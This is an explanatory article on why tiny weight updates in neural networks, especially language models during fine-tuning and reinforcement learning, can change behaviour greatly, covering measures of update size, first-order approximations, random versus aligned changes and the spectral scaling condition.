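# Why small weight changes can produce large changes in a neural network's behaviour

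## Weights, updates and how to measure their size

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the function does something useful, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. Large language models have billions of weights. A training run often changes each of them by a very small amount, yet it can change the model's behaviour enormously. Much of the explanation depends on how the size of the weight change is measured, because several reasonable measures can give results that differ by large factors.

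### Layers and starting weights

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of weights (a matrix) and passes on the resulting vector. If $h$ is the incoming vector and $W$ is the matrix, the output is $Wh$. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the incoming numbers, with its own set of weights. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, such as one that replaces negatives with zero. Without that step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) nevertheless begins with a network that has no nonlinear step, because the basic facts about weight sizes already show up there.

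*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents two open language models from start to finish. The smaller one has about 7 billion weights in 32 layers, and the vectors that run between the layers are 4,096 numbers long. The model outputs a score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

A network's initialisation is the set of weights it has when training starts. These weights are random in a new network, but if training resumes from an already trained model, they are that model's weights. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that random weights for language models are commonly drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, although two DeepSeek models used 0.006. Training changes the typical size of a weight, so 0.02 is only a rough guide, but it is accurate enough for the arithmetic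 below.

### How training moves a weight

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats with a fresh batch of examples. In its plain form, each step subtracts the gradient times a constant, the learning rate $\eta$, from the weights.

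The difference between a weight matrix after training and before it is the update, $\Delta W$. The word applies to a single step and to a whole run. After an update the layer computes

$$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h,$$

so the update acts on the incoming vector just as a second, smaller layer would, and the two outputs add. If earlier layers moved too, $h$ itself will have shifted.

Under plain gradient descent, the learning rate alone does not determine how far a weight moves, because the gradient may be large or tiny. Most large language models train with Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients ($m$) and of their squares ($v$), and it moves the weight by $\eta \cdot m/\sqrt{v}$ against the gradient, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If every gradient is multiplied by ten, both $m$ and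 $\sqrt{v}$ grow tenfold, so the step stays the same. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) notes that the scale of a plain gradient step follows the gradient, whereas the scale of an Adam step follows the learning rate alone. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by nearly the full $\eta$ each step. If the signs keep flipping, $m$ shrinks towards zero while $v$ does not, and the weight hardly moves. The learning rate is therefore roughly a ceiling on how far any weight moves in one step. An exception is a weight whose gradient suddenly becomes nonzero after a long time at zero. With the default settings, Kingma and Ba's bound for this case is about 3.2 times the learning rate.

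### The stages of training a language model

A model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Olmo 3's 7B model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, or about 1.4 million steps. Any training after pretraining is called post-training, or fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example answers. It maximises the average of $\log \pi(y|x)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer from a fixed collection and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

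In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The program may be an answer checker, a set of rules or a suite of executable tests (*Sparsity Curse*, 2026), whereas older methods train a second network to act as judge. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that RLVR was preferred for the Mellum 2 coding model because every prompt allowed an unambiguous check, so a judge's errors could not distort the training signal. The objective resembles that of SFT, with two differences (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, *RL's Razor*, 2025). The answers $y$ come from the model itself, and each $\log \pi(y|x)$ is multiplied by a number that is positive for answers that score above the others for the same prompt and negative for those that score below.

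Learning rates fall steeply from one training stage to the next. The comparison below sets them against a weight of 0.02, using figures from three sources: Ettinger and colleagues; *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), on a related model; and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the previous generation.

| Stage | Learning rate | Share of a 0.02 weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 7B (peak) | 3×10⁻⁴ | 1.5% | Ettinger and colleagues |
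| SFT, 7B | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 0.125% | *Olmo Hybrid* |
| SFT, 32B | 4×10⁻⁶ | 0.02% | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| DPO, 7B | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.005% | *Olmo Hybrid* |
| RLVR, 7B | 4×10⁻⁷ | 0.002% | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |

At the RLVR learning rate, a thousand Adam steps that all pushed a weight in the same direction would move it by about 0.0004, or 2% of 0.02. The actual movement is usually smaller, because real gradients are rarely that consistent.

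### Small in the weights, large in the behaviour

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far each training stage moved the weights of several openly released models, as a fraction of the weights' overall size at the start of that stage. Long stretches of pretraining moved them by 37 to 38%, and SFT stages by 15 to 16%. Reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model moved them by 0.06 to 0.15%, and DPO stages by 0.01 to 0.1%. Yet the 7B Instruct version of Olmo 3 scored 6.7% on a 2024 American mathematics contest after SFT, 23.5% after DPO and 44.3% after RLVR. Long stretches of pretraining move the weights far more but change behaviour only slowly.

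The size of a weight change can be measured in absolute terms or relative to the weight's starting value. A weight that goes from 0.02 to 0.0201 has moved by 0.0001, or half a percent of its starting value. Neither figure determines how much the network's behaviour changes. If the weight only ever multiplies zeros, for example, it could double without affecting the output.

Relative change can also be measured in more than one way. Adding 0.0001 to each of two weights, 0.02 and 0.0001, increases the first by 0.5% and the second by 100%, so the average relative change per weight is about 50%. If we treat the pair as a vector, as Shiromani does with whole models, the length of the change divided by the length of the original is 0.7%. A real network has many weights near zero, and they can dominate the per-weight average.

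Published figures show the same spread. *TopoTuner* (2026) averages each weight's own relative change and reports 13 to 26% for full fine-tuning of three language models on school mathematics problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports about 0.1% for most weight matrices of a 14-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The models and training runs differ, so the formula does not explain the whole gap, but the two-weight example shows how much of it the formula could explain.

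Counting the weights that changed has the same problem, because the count depends on the chosen threshold. *TopoTuner* counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.000001, and 15 to 31% of the weights in those runs qualify. *What Broke & Why* sets the threshold at 1% of the standard deviation of the weight's matrix. For a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, that is 0.0002, or 200 times the *TopoTuner* threshold. No weight exceeded the *What Broke & Why* threshold in either the full run or a companion run with low-rank adapters (small add-on matrices that train in place of the original weights).

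The kind of training does not determine the size of the weight change either. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) applied reinforcement learning and SFT separately to the same two base models. The relative change was about 0.14% in both models after reinforcement learning, and 0.35% in one and 0.94% in the other after SFT. SFT changed the weights more than reinforcement learning did, as in Shiromani's data, but by far less than 15%.

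"The weights barely moved" has no meaning without a stated measure of size. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) makes this point about a class of very wide networks. As these networks get wider, each weight moves less, but the length of the whole vector of changes does not shrink. For example, a million weights that each move by 0.001 form a change of length 1.

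### Four numbers for one matrix

Because weights come in matrices, it helps to have measures that respect the matrix. Four of them recur in the research:

- **Entry size** is the root-mean-square of the numbers in the matrix: square them, average the squares, take the square root.
- **The Frobenius norm** is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals the entry size times the square root of the number of entries.
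- **The spectral norm** is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Mathematicians also know it as the largest singular value.
- **The stable rank** is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It gives a rough count of the directions that carry the matrix's size.

Take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squares of the entries of $A$ sum to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so its entry size is $\sqrt{10/4} \approx 1.58$ and its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. $A$ turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), a stretch of 3, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, a stretch of 1. These are the largest and smallest stretches, so the spectral norm is 3. The stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.11, so nearly all of the size of $A$ lies along one direction.

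Changing the sign of the bottom-right entry makes the second row 1, −2. The magnitudes of the entries are unchanged, so the entry size and the Frobenius norm stay the same. But the new matrix stretches every vector by the same factor, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so its spectral norm is now $\sqrt{5}$ instead of 3, and its stable rank has risen to 2.

Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, show that the stable rank of any nonzero matrix lies between 1 and its ordinary rank. It can be far below the ordinary rank. For example, if each singular value is half the one before, the ordinary rank is as large as the matrix allows, but the stable rank never exceeds 4/3. Doubling every entry of an update leaves its stable rank unchanged, so stable rank describes the update's shape and doesn't measure its size.

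The four measures cannot differ very much in a 2×2 matrix, but they can in a language model. For example, an update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with an entry size of 0.00001 has a Frobenius norm of about 0.041. Its spectral norm is also 0.041 if its stable rank is 1, but 64 times smaller, about 0.0006, if the update spreads evenly over all 4,096 directions.

### Measuring what the network does

The most direct way to measure a change in behaviour is to run the same input through the old and new networks and subtract the old output from the new one. For a language model, the output could be the logits. For a single layer, it is the vector it passes on.

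Logits are awkward to compare across models, so researchers often turn them into probabilities and use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new model gives probabilities $p_i$ to the possible next tokens and the old model gives $q_i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they differ more. Its value depends on the text used. Shiromani averages over a mixture of web pages, chat, mathematics and code, while Shenfeld and colleagues average over prompts from the task the model has just learned. The value also depends on which model comes first in the formula. The two papers use "forward KL" for opposite orders, although both orders give nearly the same value when the change is small.

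Most users care about task accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, and KL divergence can be a poor guide to how much accuracy changes. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and a question has one right answer and one wrong answer. If training raises the right answer's probability from 49% to 51%, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the model now gets the question right. If training instead raises the probability from 60% to 95%, the KL divergence is 0.33, about four hundred times as much, but accuracy doesn't change.

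Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well weight measures track behavioural ones by studying forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, continued training it on digits alone, and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Across many such runs, the KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, the spectral norm of the weight change for 58%, and the sum of the absolute weight changes for 34%. KL divergence has an advantage here because forgetting is itself a change in behaviour, but the two were measured on different images, so the result is not circular. In language models, KL divergence accounted for less of the variation, at 71%.

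## How many tiny weight changes add up in one output

When one weight in a network changes by a small enough amount, an output such as the logit of a single token changes in proportion. The constant of proportionality is the output's sensitivity to that weight. If the sensitivity is 3, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.003.

When all the weights change, the effects approximately add:

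$$\Delta f \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i.$$

The change in the output is approximately $\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\Delta w_i$, where $f$ is the output, $\Delta w_i$ is the change in weight $i$, and $\partial f/\partial w_i$ is the output's sensitivity to that weight. If we change the weights one at a time, each change moves the output by about its size times the current sensitivity. As long as the earlier changes barely alter the later sensitivities, we can use the starting sensitivities throughout, which gives the sum above. This is a first-order approximation. The list of all the sensitivities is the gradient of the output, so the sum is the dot product of the gradient and the weight change.

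The formula is exact for a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The output's sensitivity to each weight is the input that the weight multiplies.

### Why the terms add instead of cancelling

In a network with billions of weights, the sum has billions of tiny terms. If their signs were random, most of them would cancel, but gradient descent prevents this, at least for a single training example.

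It changes each weight by $-\eta$ times the gradient of the loss. The loss depends on the weights only through the output, so its gradient for weight $i$ is $L'(f)\cdot\partial f/\partial w_i$, where $L'(f)$ is how fast the loss rises as the output rises. That factor is the same for every weight. Putting the resulting changes into the sum gives

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\, L'(f) \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right)^2.$$

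Squares are never negative, so every weight change moves the output in the same direction, towards a lower loss. Weights with positive and negative sensitivities move in opposite directions, so multiplying each weight's change by its sensitivity gives the same sign. The signs also match under Adam when gradients are consistent. Each weight then moves by about $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and the output changes by about $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute sensitivities.

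Training averages over many examples, and the signs of the weight changes that suit one example may not suit another. The same formula applies to a different input, whose output changes by the dot product of its own gradient with the update. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, compared the gradients for factual prompts ("The capital of France is") with those for their negations ("The capital of France is not"). They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The average was 0.85 in the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B and 0.62 in Olmo 3 7B, counting only the weights of the last block and the output layer. The weight changes from a small step that makes "Paris" more likely after the first prompt will therefore usually add up in the second output too, wrongly making "Paris" more likely there.

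### Ten thousand changes of one percent

Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and each weight is +0.01 or −0.01. If every weight changes by 0.0001, or 1% of its size, and each change has the same sign as its input, then each change adds 0.0001 to the output. Together they raise the output by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.

If the signs are random instead, about half the products are positive and half negative, but they rarely cancel exactly. For $n$ independent terms of size $c$ with random signs, the square of the sum averages $nc^2$, because the cross terms average to zero. The typical size of the sum is therefore $c\sqrt{n}$, compared with $cn$ when the signs match. Here it is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, which is smaller than the sum with matching signs by a factor of 100, the square root of the number of weights.

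The same rule gives the size of the original output. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the signs of the inputs, 10,000 products of size 0.01 add up to about 1. So a coordinated 1% change in the weights moves the output by 100% of its typical size, while a random 1% change moves it by 1%.

Even weak coordination matters. If only 51% of the signs match, there are 200 more helpful changes than harmful ones, and the output moves by 0.02 on average, twice the typical random result. At 55%, it moves by 0.1.

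### The same sum at any width

In the worked example, the weights and inputs had convenient sizes. Liu and colleagues show how the sizes change as a network grows, starting with a network that has a single number $x$ as input and one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(w; x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\, \sigma(w_i x).$$

The function $\sigma$ is smooth and nonlinear. Each output sign $v_i$ is fixed at +1 or −1. Training adjusts only the $w_i$, which start at random values of size about 1. The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ keeps the initial output at a moderate size, since $m$ terms with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{m}$.

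The output's sensitivity to one weight $w_i$ is $v_i\,\sigma'(w_i x)\,x/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. This sensitivity shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the network widens, so a single weight in a wide network has almost no influence. But if all $m$ weights move by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, with signs that make their effects add up, each contributes about $1/m$ and the output changes by about 1. The table leaves out constant factors.

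| Width $m$ | Change in each weight | Contribution of each weight | Output change, matched signs | Output change, random signs | Length of the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

The last column is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It stays at 1 because there are $m$ squared changes of about $1/m$ each.

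### How far the weights have to move

Liu and colleagues also prove that no cleverer way of sharing out the change could make that length vanish. Suppose the network starts with output $f(w_0)$ and training ends at weights $w^*$ where the output equals the target $y$. Draw a straight line from $w_0$ to $w^*$. Over any short stretch of the line, the output changes by at most the length of the stretch times the length of the gradient there, because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. If $G$ is the largest length the gradient can have, the output changes by at most $G$ times the whole distance. It has to change by $|f(w_0) - y|$, so

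$$\|w^* - w_0\| \ge \frac{|f(w_0) - y|}{G}.$$

If the initial error is 1 and the gradient's length is at most 1, the weights must move a distance of at least 1 to eliminate the error. A hundred million weights could each move just 0.0001, but the total distance would still be 1. This bound does not rely on the first-order approximation, since it allows the gradient to vary along the line.

The bound stays above a fixed positive value as the network widens only if $G$ does not grow with the width. In the worked example with 10,000 inputs, the gradient is the list of inputs and has length 100, so moving the output by 1 requires a weight change of length at least 0.01. The matched change, 10,000 changes of 0.0001, has exactly this length. The tutorial *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* analyses a hidden-layer network of this kind, whose output weights start at about $1/\sqrt{m}$ with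 no separate factor in front. Its gradient grows like $\sqrt{m}$, so the required distance shrinks as the network widens. The starting weights have a length of about $\sqrt{m}$ in both this network and that of Liu and colleagues. The fraction of that length they have to move therefore falls like $1/m$ in the tutorial's network and like $1/\sqrt{m}$ in that of Liu and colleagues. In the tutorial's animations of networks with widths 10, 100 and 1,000, weight changes during training are visible only at width 10.

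The bound is also only a minimum, because weights can move much further without affecting the output if their contributions cancel or the output is insensitive to them.

### Random changes in trained models

By the first-order formula, a change along the gradient in a model with 7 billion weights should move an output about 84,000 times (the square root of 7 billion) as much as a typical random change of the same length.

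Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, calculate the effect of random weight changes. If every weight receives an independent random change with standard deviation $s$, the resulting change in the output has standard deviation $s$ times the gradient's length. The number of weights does not appear in this formula because adding weights lengthens the random change in proportion to the square root of their number, but reduces its alignment with the gradient by the same factor.

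Language models tolerate a lot of random change. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to every weight of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on a coding benchmark fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, a tenth the size of a typical weight (0.02). The score fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. They then used gradients to search for the most damaging change of a given length. Along that direction, the tested models lost all the measured abilities at the smallest distance tried.

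Ordinary fine-tuning moves a model's weights much less than the noise these models withstand. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to Qwen2.5-7B moved its weights by a total distance of about 251, and the model still kept a safety score of at least 0.9. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, moved its weights by 3.14. However, benchmark scores make noise look more harmless than it is, because they change only when an answer switches between right and wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on the model's probabilities, the flat region disappeared and performance varied smoothly with the noise.

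Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, found that random changes to a ResNet-18 image classifier had to be about 100 times as long as gradient-aligned ones to raise the training loss by a similar amount. This result does not test the square-root rule, which would suggest a factor of over 3,000 for the network's roughly 11 million weights. The researchers averaged the loss over random changes, which cancels the first-order effects completely. The remaining rise in loss comes from curvature, which the first-order formula leaves out.

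Larger random changes can also have visible and sometimes useful effects. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise of standard deviation 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models and found that some of the noisy copies did better than the original on particular tasks. The share of better copies rose with model size. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's theorem implies that the best of 5,000 random changes should raise a score by roughly four times the typical random effect, which is still far less than a factor of 84,000.

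### Tiny changes to the input

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) earlier used the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, they proposed that such inputs exist because networks behave almost linearly and have many input numbers.

The argument starts from the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, where each input number may change by at most $\varepsilon$. The sum rises most when every input changes by the full $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as its weight. The rise is then $\varepsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight, so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input numbers, so changes with matched signs typically move the sum nearly 400 times as far as changes with random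 signs. Because $w$ and $x$ are interchangeable in the weighted sum, the same calculation applies when the inputs are fixed and the weights change, as in the worked example above.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raised the loss. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changes of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, a change of 0.007 per pixel, too small to see, altered the label of a photograph.

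"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared coordinated changes to images with random ones. After ordinary training, a network for recognizing handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on adversarial images reduced this error rate to 17.9%, while training on images with random pixel noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%. According to the paper, random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so in many cases it has essentially no effect on the network.

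The lower bound on weight movement has a counterpart for inputs. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that flipping a linear classifier's decision takes an input change of length just over $|w \cdot x|/\|w\|$. The numerator is how far the output has to move, and the denominator is the length of the output's gradient with respect to the input.

Researchers dispute whether near-linearity explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation on networks made of many exactly linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version usually lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which both images share one linear piece, but not approximate linearity, since a line of many short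 segments can still be nearly straight. A rival account, one of several listed in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), attributes adversarial examples to features of the data that predict the label well but are easy to disturb. The dispute concerns deep networks and their training data, and does not affect the arithmetic for a single weighted sum, which is exact.

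### Where the formula stops working

The first-order formula assumes that the sensitivities stay constant as the weights change. In a deep network they don't, because the effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the others. In a chain of 32 layers with one weight each, all equal to 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. If every weight rises by 1%, the formula gives an output increase of 0.32, and the true increase is 0.37. If every weight rises by 10%, the formula gives 3.2, but the true increase is about 20. Real layers do not multiply together this simply, but changes in different layers still interact.

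Chang and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3-4B. For each of 100 facts, they moved one layer's weights along the gradient of the correct answer's logit and compared the actual change in the logit with the predicted change. The actual change was 97 to 100% of the predicted change for total distances from 0.00001 to 0.001, 89% at 0.01, and 21% at 0.1. If the layer has roughly 100 million weights, a total distance of 0.1 is a typical change of 0.00001 per weight, so the formula can be inaccurate even when individual weights change very little.

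The first-order formula stays accurate over much larger distances in random directions than along the gradient. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, added noise to all the weights of Olmo 3 7B and recorded where the model's most probable next token changed. The formula reproduced 97.5% of these changes when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.00025, 89.7% at 0.001 and 25.3% at 0.006. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 across 7 billion weights has a length of about 84, hundreds of times the distance at which the formula failed along the gradient in Qwen3-4B. The models and measures differ, but a gap this large suggests that the formula does not fail at the same distance in every direction.

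The limit also depends on what one is predicting. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko studied how random weight changes affect the loss of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, applying each change once as drawn and once with all its signs reversed. Reversing the signs reverses the first-order effect but leaves the main effect of curvature unchanged, so comparing the two measurements separates the two effects. The first-order effect dominated when the changes had a standard deviation of around 0.0001. Above that, curvature dominated and random changes damaged the model. On one set of science questions, curvature dominated at every scale they tried.

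The first-order formula can stay accurate over a whole fine-tuning run, though it does not always. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured its error on two tasks for four language models. The errors were between 0.0065 and 0.018 for the models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and between 0.0007 and 0.0015 for those with 13 and 34 billion. Four models from different families cannot establish a trend, but the smaller errors in the larger models fit the theory of Liu and colleagues, in which curvature decreases as networks widen. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how far a fine-tuned model can move from its first-order approximation, and notes that earlier experiments found fine-tuning runs the approximation did not describe.

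## Why a layer responds to the structure of an update

A layer's weights form a matrix, but the first-order sum treats all the network's weights as one long list. The weights in each column of the matrix multiply the same incoming number, which gives gradient updates a particular structure. Two updates with equally large entries can change a layer's output by very different amounts. Yang and colleagues explain the difference with elementary linear algebra.

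### The update from a single example

Consider a layer that computes $z = Wh$ and takes one gradient step on one example. Let $g$ be the backward signal, which gives, for each number in $z$, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies $h_j$ and adds the product to $z_i$, so the gradient for that weight is $g_i h_j$. Together these products form a matrix, the outer product of $g$ and $h$, and the update is

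$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g h^\top.$$

Each row of this matrix is a multiple of $h$. Multiplying it by any vector $x$ gives

$$\Delta W x = -\eta\,(h \cdot x)\, g.$$

Multiplying the update by $x$ always gives a vector along $g$, so the update has rank one. The dot product of $x$ with $h$ affects only the vector's length and sign. The update stretches $h$ by its spectral norm, $\eta\|g\|\|h\|$, which is the most it can stretch any vector, and it maps every vector perpendicular to $h$ to zero.

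For example, if $\eta = 0.1$, $g = (1, 2)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, the rows of the update are (−0.3, −0.4) and (−0.6, −0.8). The update maps (3, 4) to (−2.5, −5), which is about 1.12 times as long, but it maps (4, −3), which has the same length as (3, 4), to (0, 0).

A random starting matrix has no single input direction that it stretches far more than all others. If its entries are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and it has $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, it stretches any given vector by about $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. Its spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch any vector, is about $\sigma(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})$. For a square matrix, this is only about twice the typical stretch.

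### A layer 4,096 wide

Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and its initial weights have a standard deviation of 1/64. The matrix then has a Frobenius norm of 64 and a spectral norm of about 2. An incoming vector with entries of about 1 has length 64, and so does the output.

A rank-one update with a spectral norm of 1 also has a Frobenius norm of 1. Spread over 4,096² entries, that gives an entry size of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, which is 1.6% of the initial entry size. If the input points along the one direction the update responds to, the update adds a vector of length 64 to an output of length 64, a change of 100%. A random input of the same length typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with that direction, so its output changes by only 1.6%.

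The table compares this update with two others that have the same entry size, 0.00024, and the same Frobenius norm, 1.

| Update | Spectral norm | Stable rank | Largest change in output | Change for a random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.6% |
| Independent random entries | 0.031 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Equal stretch in every direction | 0.016 | 4,096 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

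The last column is the same in every row because the average squared response to a random input depends only on the Frobenius norm. The norm is a good guide to how a layer responds to random vectors, but training builds updates from the vectors that actually pass through the layer.

Adam largely keeps this structure. If it moves every weight by $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient, the update still has rank one, because the sign of $g_i h_j$ is the sign of $g_i$ times the sign of $h_j$. If the entries of $h$ follow a normal distribution, the response to $h$ is about 80% of the largest possible.

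In a layer 4,096 wide, such a step has a spectral norm of 1 at a learning rate of 0.00024, slightly below the peak rate of 0.0003 used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B. Real steps are smaller and less coordinated because a batch mixes many examples. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the entries of an update are typically 0.2 to 0.4 times the learning rate in size for AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

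### The spectral scaling condition

Yang and colleagues use this structure to work out how large updates should be in networks of different widths. They want the entries of each hidden vector to have a size of about 1 at any width, and they want training to change those entries by about 1. A hidden vector with $n$ entries then has length about $\sqrt{n}$. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs has to turn a vector of length about $\sqrt{n}$ into one of length about $\sqrt{m}$, so it needs a stretch of about $\sqrt{m/n}$.

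The spectral scaling condition therefore requires both the weight matrix and its update to have a spectral norm proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$. If the updates are smaller, the change in the hidden vectors can vanish as the network widens, and if they are larger, training diverges. The condition leads to the same rules as maximal update parametrisation (μP), a recipe for initial weights and learning rates that Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived in 2021 using much harder mathematics.

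Their conversion table gives the other measures of size under this condition, leaving out constant factors. Shapes are outputs by inputs.

| Matrix | Shape | Stable rank | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Entry size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | $n \times n$ | $n$ | 1 | $\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Update | $n \times n$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1/n$ |
| Initial weights | $1 \times n$ | 1 | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
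| Update | $1 \times n$ | 1 | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
| Initial weights | $m \times n$ | $\min(m,n)$ | $\sqrt{m/n}$ | $\sqrt{\min(m,n)\,m/n}$ | $\sqrt{\min(m,n)}/n$ |
| Update | $m \times n$ | 1 | $\sqrt{m/n}$ | $\sqrt{m/n}$ | $1/n$ |

In a square layer of width $n$, the entries of the update are smaller than the initial weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, even though the update and the initial weight matrix have comparable spectral norms. In a layer with a single output, the entries are also comparable in size, because a matrix with one row always has rank one.

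Some earlier training methods kept each update at a fixed fraction of the weights' Frobenius norm. Suppose that fraction is 1% and the update has rank one. In a square layer 64 wide, the initial Frobenius norm is 8, so the update has a spectral norm of 0.08 and changes the response to an aligned input by 8%. In a layer 4,096 wide, a 1% update changes the response by 64%. Bernstein co-wrote a 2020 analysis that supported such methods. According to the 2023 paper, that analysis wrongly assumed that weights and updates have the same structure.

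### How a change reaches the next layer

When training changes a layer's input as well as its weights, the new output is $(W + \Delta W)(h + \Delta h)$. Multiplying out and subtracting the old output $Wh$ leaves three terms:

$$\Delta z = \Delta W\, h + W\, \Delta h + \Delta W\, \Delta h.$$

The first term is the update's effect on the old input. The second is the change from earlier layers, passed on by the old weights, and the third is the update's effect on that change. In the 4,096-wide example, suppose the old input has length 64 and the change from earlier layers has length 16. The first term has length 64 if the old input is aligned with the update. The second has length about 16, since the random matrix roughly preserves lengths. The third has length 16 if the change in the input is aligned with the update, but only about 0.25 if it points in a random direction.

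Yang and colleagues apply the formula to each layer in turn, starting with the first. Training does not change the first layer's input, which is the data, so only the first term remains there. At each later layer, the spectral norms limit the size of all three terms. The change in the output also cannot be much smaller than the first term unless the other two cancel it almost exactly.

### Two experiments on photographs

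A batch usually contains many examples, and its gradient is the average of their rank-one gradients. The average of 300 such matrices could have rank 300. Yang and colleagues tested this in networks with two hidden layers of 300 units each, using batches of different sizes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The stable rank of the update to the middle matrix stayed below 10 even for large batches. They also measured how much the update stretched the incoming vectors, as a fraction of its spectral norm, and this alignment fell little with larger batches. The results looked similar after training.

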